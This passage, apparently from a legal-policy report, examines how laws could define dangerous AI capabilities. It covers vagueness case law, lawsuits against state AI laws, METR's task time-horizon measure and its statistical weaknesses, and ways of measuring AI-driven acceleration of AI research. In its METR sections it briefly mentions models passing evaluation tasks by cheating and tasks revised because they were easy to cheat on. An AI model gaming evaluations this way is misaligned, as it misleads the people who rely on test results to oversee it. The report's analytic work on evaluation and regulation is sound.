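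*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning to a law used in deportation cases, which referred to crimes with a "substantial risk" that the offender would use physical force, and *United States v. Davis* (2019) to a similar clause in a law on using guns during violent crimes. Deportation is formally civil, but in *Dimaya* the Court applied the strict test for criminal laws because the consequences are so severe. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether civil laws should get an easier test at all. A drafter who relies on civil penalties to excuse loose wording therefore takes some risk, especially if the penalty could close a business.

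SB 53's phrase about capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" has part of the same problem. The law specifies how severe the harm must be, but on likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A regulator might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 deaths material while a developer might not, and the word "could" lowers the required likelihood further.

The other uncertainty in *Johnson* is less serious here because a company assesses a real model with real test results, and no rule requires it to ignore them. In *Johnson*, the Court expressly approved of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. But the assessor must still imagine the attack, and one who pictures a trained chemist asking the model for help may reach a different answer from one who pictures a teenager.

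Courts would probably uphold the phrase in SB 53, where it mainly requires companies to describe thresholds that they choose themselves. They would be much more likely to strike it down in a criminal ban on training any model that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Before training there is no model to test, so a jury would have to imagine an ordinary model of that size and guess what people might do with it. That is very close to what the Court rejected. A drafter could reduce the problem by specifying the attacker's skills, the help available without the model and the minimum probability of harm.

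### Legal certainty and the Kalkar reactor

European courts ask similar questions under the principle of legal certainty, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to foresee how they apply. In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that some uncertainty is inherent in legal rules. It asked whether the rule was so ambiguous that readers could not resolve their doubts with sufficient certainty.

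The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, also accepts more vagueness in laws when they are applied to professionals than when they are applied to ordinary people. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling products such as vitamin C, on the grounds that they were "medicinal products" that only pharmacies could sell. French courts had disagreed about whether such products were medicinal. The human rights court still upheld the conviction, partly because someone who runs a business can take legal advice and is used to proceeding with caution. AI companies would find it even harder to claim that they couldn't have known what the law prohibited.

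The phrase "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act has no scale, but it is easier to defend than it looks because the Commission uses it to decide whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Once the Commission designates a model, the company knows which duties apply. It can dispute the decision, but it doesn't have to guess from the phrase alone whether it is breaking the law.

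Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the fullest defense of a loose technical standard in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage required by the "state of science and technology". A nearby farmer challenged the license, and a lower court doubted whether parliament could leave so much undecided.

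The constitutional court upheld the phrase. It reasoned that writing fixed safety requirements into the statute would have protected people less, because the requirements would soon have fallen behind knowledge. It also held that parliament didn't have to exclude every conceivable danger, because that would rule out almost any licensing of technology, and that people have to accept the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of practical reason.

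The judgment distinguished three levels of strictness that are still useful to drafters:

- "Generally accepted rules of technology" requires what most practitioners already do. Officials can check this easily, but it lags behind the best methods.
- "State of the art" requires the most advanced methods available, so officials have to take a position when engineers disagree.
- "State of science and technology" requires whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the operator gets no license.

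Article 55 of the EU AI Act uses the middle level. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A company can meet this duty by running the best available test, even if that test can't show whether the model is dangerous. Under the standard in the Kalkar case, the lack of an adequate test would count against the company.

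The comparison is limited because the science of testing AI models is much younger than reactor engineering was in 1978, and the companies that have to follow it produce a large part of it. By 1978 reactor engineers had expert commissions and years of operating experience, so "the state of science" referred to a body of knowledge that a judge could ask about.

### Lawsuits over AI laws

By early December 2026, vagueness had come up in lawsuits against AI laws in California, Colorado and Hawaii. None of these laws defines a dangerous capability, but the lawsuits show how judges react to vague wording about AI.

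The most useful ruling concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The AI company xAI sued, arguing that this phrase was too vague and that the law failed to define "dataset" and "data point". On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

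The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces Judge Bernal's reasons. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but the law follows it with a list of twelve required topics. Because the list is open-ended, xAI argued that it couldn't know what else to include. Bernal answered that a law can be clear enough without any list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably sufficient. Bernal also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

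Judge Bernal left some questions open. The law refers to "training" data in one place and data used in "development" in another, and he wanted evidence of how the industry uses these terms. xAI also asked whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else. But xAI was challenging the law only as it applied to xAI, and it hadn't claimed to have any licensed systems, so this hypothetical problem didn't support its challenge.

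Companies can sue before they are fined. Bernal let xAI's case proceed because the company had published only a limited summary and California would not rule out enforcement against it (PPC Land, 2026). The appeal was still undecided on November 28 (Popular AI, 2026). At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeals court may therefore view the open-ended list less favorably.

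xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act led to a change in the law without a ruling on vagueness. The Act regulated "high-risk" systems and "algorithmic discrimination". It defined both terms, but xAI, which sued in April 2026, called the definitions inadequate. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports that xAI also argued that the Act's "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement" because only the attorney general could enforce it.

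The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and in May the legislature passed a replacement law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

The replacement also contains a vague phrase. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). LawFuel reports that this time the legislature required the attorney general to adopt rules clarifying the phrase by that date, and that the attorney general has promised not to enforce the law until the rules are complete. The rules would give companies the notice that the broadcasters in *FCC v. Fox* lacked.

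On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in a suit brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The law made it a crime, during election periods, to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" made with AI or other digital technology, in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. The blog Legal Insurrection reports that Park called the law "unconstitutionally vague".

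The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) rests partly on vagueness but heavily on free speech, and finds that Hawaii had less restrictive ways to protect its elections. Park's remark that the law required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm is part of the free speech analysis, not a general rule against defining AI dangers by risk. The order's point about enforcement is easier to apply to other laws. Candidates would sue only over deepfakes that hurt them, so a law that looked neutral would punish only one kind of speech.

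Companies don't always choose this argument. A fourth lawsuit, xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, relies on the First Amendment instead, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In September, the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had sued late, and xAI appealed.

### Three phrases under the tests

President Biden's 2023 order gave examples of dangerous tasks. One, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes it, was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use weapons of mass destruction. "Substantially" is a matter of degree like the one in *Nash*, and courts would probably accept it. "Barrier of entry" is weaker, because it could refer to knowledge, money or time. For example, a model might save a novice six months of reading without reducing the cost of a laboratory.

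The order used technical conditions, starting with its compute threshold, to determine which companies had to report to the government, and didn't rely on the phrase for this. The phrase would probably be clear enough for a civil reporting law that did rely on it, especially alongside the order's two other examples. A criminal law using the phrase would need to specify the barrier and a baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine.

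SB 53's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" works well when a court applies it to past events, because the judge can assess actual conduct with logs as evidence. But the phrase is also part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which companies have to assess in advance. They have to predict how closely other people will supervise the model, without logs to consult. The law would be easier to apply if it required companies to assume that nobody is supervising.

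Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling of progress that is "substantially attributable" to automation. A company's own policy can't be void for vagueness, because it isn't a law. But SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so California could sue a developer for violating its own framework. The developer could hardly claim that it lacked fair notice of words it had written. It would have a better chance arguing that it had interpreted them reasonably, which is easier when the words are vague. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, unless a regulator can insist on precise ones.

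The same tests apply to the draft definition of automated AI research, which covers a developer "whose rate of AI progress has doubled" largely because of AI. "Largely" is the kind of word that courts have accepted since *Nash*. "Rate of AI progress" is riskier because, like Oklahoma's "current rate" of wages, it sounds like a number but doesn't specify how to calculate it. A developer could use benchmark scores, effective compute or the time between releases, and get a different answer each time.

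## Task length as a measure of autonomy

Of the five properties that people call autonomy, the ability to complete tasks that take experts a long time is the easiest to express as a number. Anthropic's early policy used tasks of 2 to 8 hours but didn't specify how many a model had to complete. METR's method fills that gap by estimating a model's 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human experts' working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

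### From timed experts to a curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as fast as they can (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, METR records a 4-hour task (the square root of 2 × 8). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the set it used for most of 2026, and relied on an expert's figure for those instead.

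The model then attempts each task several times without human help. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff look for attempts in which the model passed by cheating. METR gives less weight to tasks that are variants of each other, so that sixteen variants count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Models pass most short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR summarizes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

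> P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h / t)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and e is about 2.718. log2(h / t) is the number of times t must double to reach h. The slope, b, determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and b that best fit the model's results.

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

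> horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For an 80% success rate, p / (1 − p) is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives about 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. This is a factor of about 5, which makes the 80% horizon about 3.2 hours.

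| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

A legal definition such as "able to complete tasks that take an expert 8 hours" is incomplete without a required success rate. This model should succeed on 65% of attempts at such tasks, so the law would cover it if the required rate were 50% but not if it were 80%. Requiring near-certain success would be useless. The formula puts this model's 99% horizon at under five minutes, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

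The slope's units can also cause errors. Nguyen and Fithian measure it per doubling, as above, but METR uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling is about 0.87 in METR's units. Putting 0.6 into METR's version of the formula would give an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, half the correct value.

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of similar length. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So a model may be completely reliable at some tasks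 that are as long as its 50% horizon or longer, and the horizon doesn't show whether dangerous tasks are among them.

### What the hours don't mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, not to how long a model can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon.

A collection of short, separate jobs is not a long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A law that instead counted total hours of work would cover any chatbot that answers enough customer emails.

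The people METR times are also new to the project, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "2-hour" task much sooner. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, so a model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Horizons have grown at similar rates in other fields, but from very different levels, so a law on biological weapons can't use a threshold in hours taken from software engineering.

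Evidence from workplaces points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's models do worse on the jobs OpenAI staff give them than on the tasks in METR's original set.

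Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of this gap. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those Naam derived from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios are rough, because the extrapolated horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, and because employees may sometimes give a model a task that nobody could do. But even if such problems inflated the ratios tenfold, the extrapolated horizons would still be more than three times as long as the horizons for ordinary work.

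### Scores that move while the model stays the same

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and found that the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that took about 3 hours.

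In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, which it named Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some descriptions were confusing and some tasks were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The new set changed the scores of models that had not changed at all:

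| Model | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Suppose a law had required extra security for any model with a 50% horizon of at least three hours. GPT-5 would have been exempt at the end of 2025, when its estimated horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes, but covered a month later, when the estimate was 3 hours 34 minutes. After *FCC v. Fox*, a regulator could hardly punish OpenAI for lacking the extra security before the estimate changed.

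In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its calculations, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but generally raised their 80% horizons. It could therefore have moved a model away from a threshold based on the 50% horizon and toward one based on the 80% horizon.

A follow-up analysis by METR that month showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model gets better at easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to passes in the data, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A developer could therefore bring a model back under a legal threshold by making it more reliable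 on easy tasks.

By then there were also few tasks left that the best models failed. The set contained no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the data gave little indication of where a very strong model's success rate would drop. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra advised against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had published, mainly to check whether they had distorted the results, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to about 7. A handful of machine learning problems accounted for almost all of the difference, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

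On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, which was beyond what the tasks could measure. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is difficult. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and four attempts cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such work, since a lot of them would have to quit their jobs.

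### METR's November 2026 update

METR extended its measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added some tasks far longer than any in the old set and others that are more open-ended.

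Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from the news site The Information. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

METR raised the ceiling on task length mostly by estimating how long people would take, not by timing them. In a March analysis, it compared its estimates for older tasks with people's measured times and concluded that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out over a large set, but not if the estimators misjudge all long tasks in the same direction.

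The update also tested judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks matter for automated AI research because developers improve models mainly through practice on problems with checkable answers. That works well for coding and mathematics but is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the answer may not be known for months.

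Models are improving at judgment as well. On the evaluation design task, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But METR also found that none of the designs was useful. If a law's threshold were "able to design AI evaluations", a developer could cite that finding to argue that the model fell below it, and a regulator could cite the rating to argue the opposite. There are also few judgment-heavy tasks like this one, so it is difficult to forecast progress on them. METR's Matt Putz described them as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

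A long task horizon is good evidence that a model can carry out a large, well-specified project, which is one part of what "a model able to automate AI research" must do. A definition that covers models working from "only a research goal" also requires them to decide which experiments are worth running, and a week-long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that they can.

### What the statistical checks changed

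Two statistical checks in the autumn of 2026 tested how far METR's results depend on its assumptions. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

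Their method substantially changed the horizons of models in the 2 to 15 minute range, in some cases moving them outside METR's confidence intervals. The strongest models' results hardly changed, because the relationship is close to METR's assumption for most of the range above 30 minutes. Nobody knows whether it stays close beyond a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could become flat again, or unusually steep, for longer tasks, so a doubling of the horizon from one week to two might mean very little or a great deal.

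*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the times people took to complete METR's tasks. METR treats each task's time as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. Counting these failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful attempts suggest. If the times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

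The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, a model that METR puts at 4 hours should be at 9.2, and its successor at 8 hours should be at 18.4. Both scores are wrong, but the horizon has still doubled. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its longer, harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. In that case, the times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

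Changing the tasks affects the trend more than changing the statistics. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, because the new tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent models. The starting date affects the trend even more. With the newer tasks, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 (using old scores for the earliest models), but 89 days when measured from 2024.

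### Which legal uses the measure can bear

Comparing two models requires the least accuracy from the measurement, because a wrong human time or an unlucky choice of tasks affects both models if they are tested on the same tasks. The re-tested models for which METR published both old and new scores kept the same order in Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model that isn't in hours, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The chart therefore seems to rank models well even where its estimates in hours are doubtful.

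Ratios between models are less dependable than ranks. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5, but on the new ones it had only 1.5 times. A law that required a fresh risk assessment whenever a model's horizon was twice that of GPT-5 would have covered Opus 4.5 under one set of tasks and not the other. It is safer to write the duty in terms of rank:

> a model whose 50% time horizon is longer than that of every model the developer has already assessed, when an evaluator tests them on the same tasks with the same software

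The last condition matters because, on the same tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.2 minutes with METR's old testing software and 6.0 minutes with its replacement. The clause would apply to most new flagship models, which is reasonable if the duty is to assess a model but not if it is to withhold one. The European Commission could also use such a ranking, because it has to judge a model's "level of autonomy" without a scale and decide which models match the most advanced. The ranking would cover only one of the five meanings of autonomy, mostly on software tasks. It would also fail to separate the best models whenever they could do nearly every task.

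A legal threshold set at a fixed number of hours requires much more detail. The law would have to specify the version of the task set, the success rate, the testing software, the source of the human times, and which end of the uncertainty interval counts. The last is a question of proof, which a later chapter covers. Even then, measurement error would make it unclear exactly when a model crossed the threshold. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide, or about 13 months.

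An error of four months is tolerable if crossing the line means that a company has to start preparing safeguards or let outside testers examine a model, but it is far too large if a release on the wrong side of the line is a crime. The line would also have to be low enough to measure. The May 2026 essay on OpenAI's Critical level proposed that companies halt once models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months. That is about 320 working hours, or three doublings beyond the current horizon, so models could reach it in 11 months. But a single human attempt at such a task would cost METR at least $16,000. Evaluators would therefore estimate most of the completion times instead of measuring them, and a company facing a halt would dispute the estimates.

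The trend can't determine whether a duty applies to a particular model, because it describes the whole field. Determining whether one company's progress has sped up requires the measures in the next chapter. The trend is more useful for planning, though forecasts from it have been unreliable. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models were at about a working week, though on a different set of tasks. Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of trend. At the seven-month rate in METR's first results, the field would take 21 months to reach the essay's two-month line, rather than 11.

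A legislature can still use the trend to decide how soon a threshold will need revision. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach a threshold set at twice today's horizon within four months and one set at ten times today's horizon in about a year.

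## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Part (b) of the draft definition covers a developer whose rate of AI progress has doubled, largely because of AI. Applying it means measuring how fast the developer's models are improving, then working out how much of the extra speed came from AI. The slope of a capability index, a single score built from many benchmarks, measures the rate of progress. Research benchmarks, controlled trials, staff surveys and records of real use measure how much AI helps researchers, but that help can grow a great deal before progress speeds up.

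### Research benchmarks

A research benchmark gives a model a piece of AI research and scores the result. In one of Anthropic's, each new model tries to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's research did not speed up by nearly that much. If researchers spend 5% of their week speeding up code, a model that did that part instantly would make them only about 5% faster overall (1 / 0.95), because the other 95% would take as long as before.

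*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks of AI's research ability test software engineering, not the choice of what to investigate. It cites one experiment on that choice, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The systems sometimes beat human experts, but picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one.

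A benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top of its scale. In August 2026, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate in this way (Benzinga, 2026).

Tasks from a company's real work are a better guide. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

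Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, delegating it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure by hand. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, and at 46% it takes 2.12 hours. The researcher goes from 1.07 to 1.42 times as fast as without AI. But the success rate also understates how much agents improve, because staff give them harder tasks as they get better.

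### Controlled trials

In a controlled trial, experimenters randomly choose which tasks developers may do with AI, then compare how long the tasks take. This method gives the most direct evidence that AI caused a difference. Developers' own impressions are unreliable. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

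Such trials have become harder to run because developers don't want to work without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) quotes one developer who compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers therefore keep some tasks out of the trial, and these tend to be the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes each but makes no difference to the rest. With AI, the ten tasks take 6.25 hours, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial will show no speed-up.

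Many developers also run several agents at once, which complicates the measurement, as METR (2026) describes in its progress report for the same month. If three agents work on separate tasks during the same two hours, each task is recorded as taking two hours, although the developer has finished three tasks in that time. METR thinks that shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, would reduce the problem of withheld tasks. A law could hardly require a laboratory to run such trials all the time, because half of its work would have to be done without AI.

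### Staff surveys

Surveys are much cheaper. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR had expected the estimate for speed to be higher than the one for value. Someone who makes three times as many charts, because a chart now takes no effort, has not done three times as much useful work. The same respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

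Anthropic's staff have given higher figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what their figure of 4 for Mythos Preview could mean. On one straightforward reading, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay argues that this is very unlikely. Employees who answered "4" may have been thinking only about code.

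A formal finding can rely too heavily on a survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, based its case that the risk from automated research was very low partly on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on later evidence that included METR's own tests of the model.

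### Records of real use

A company's records don't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends largely on how important code is to research. Economists often model output as a product of inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code is one third and the other inputs stay the same, 8 times as much code yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If half of the new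 code is padding, researchers have only 4 times as much useful code, and research output rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers have to speed up by far more than a factor of two before progress doubles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more by working backwards from a doubled rate:

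1. Capability comes from training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If their labor and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed at which methods improve rises with the square root of labor. Labor then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so staying at the doubled rate takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess for the current requirement is 10 times.

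Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report gains of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the estimate. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally.

Under the same model, a survey answer of 4, meaning that labor is 4 times as productive, would imply that methods improve twice as fast. In Anthropic's own example of effective compute, that would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

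### The slope of a capability index

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this chain of inference because it measures the models that the research produces. Its slope is the number of points that the best models gain in a year. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from a different selection of benchmarks, so AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores.

Anterola and colleagues chose the ECI for their proposed threshold because it doesn't saturate until all of its benchmarks do. They argue that its slope can be informative even if the index misses important abilities. That holds if the missing abilities improve at a similar pace, but models may be getting better at checkable tasks much faster than at judgment.

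More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI removed this effect by drawing straight lines between successive record scores, and its main conclusions still held. Three of its four capability measures showed an acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A single new technique can therefore make measured progress accelerate, whether people or AI invented it.

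### The Mythos Preview calculation

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for a model that causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They compare a company's new model with an earlier one:

> r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)
>
> The company has crossed the threshold if r / r₀ ≥ 5 and t_new − t_old ≥ 3 months.

C is a model's index score, t is its release date, and r₀ is the company's baseline slope. The baseline period has to stay fixed. If it moved forward each year, a company that sped up steadily would keep raising its own baseline and might never cross the threshold.

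Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, scored 161 on the AECI. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had come out less than three months earlier, so the calculation starts from Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.58 points a year. For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues use the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.36 points a year. The later rate is 2.66 times the baseline (43.58 / 16.36), and because both gains are 16 points, the ratio reflects only the difference in time.

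Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points, for a score of about 175, to reach a ratio of 5. It needed only 12 points to reach a ratio of 2, so it would have comfortably crossed a bare threshold at that level. The scores come from a chart and are slightly imprecise, but small errors don't change either result. If the recent gain were 14 points and the baseline gain 18, the ratio would still be 2.07. If the recent gain were 18 and the baseline gain 14, it would be 3.43.

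The choice of starting model matters far more:

| Period ending with Mythos Preview | Gain | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| From Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| From Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.26 |

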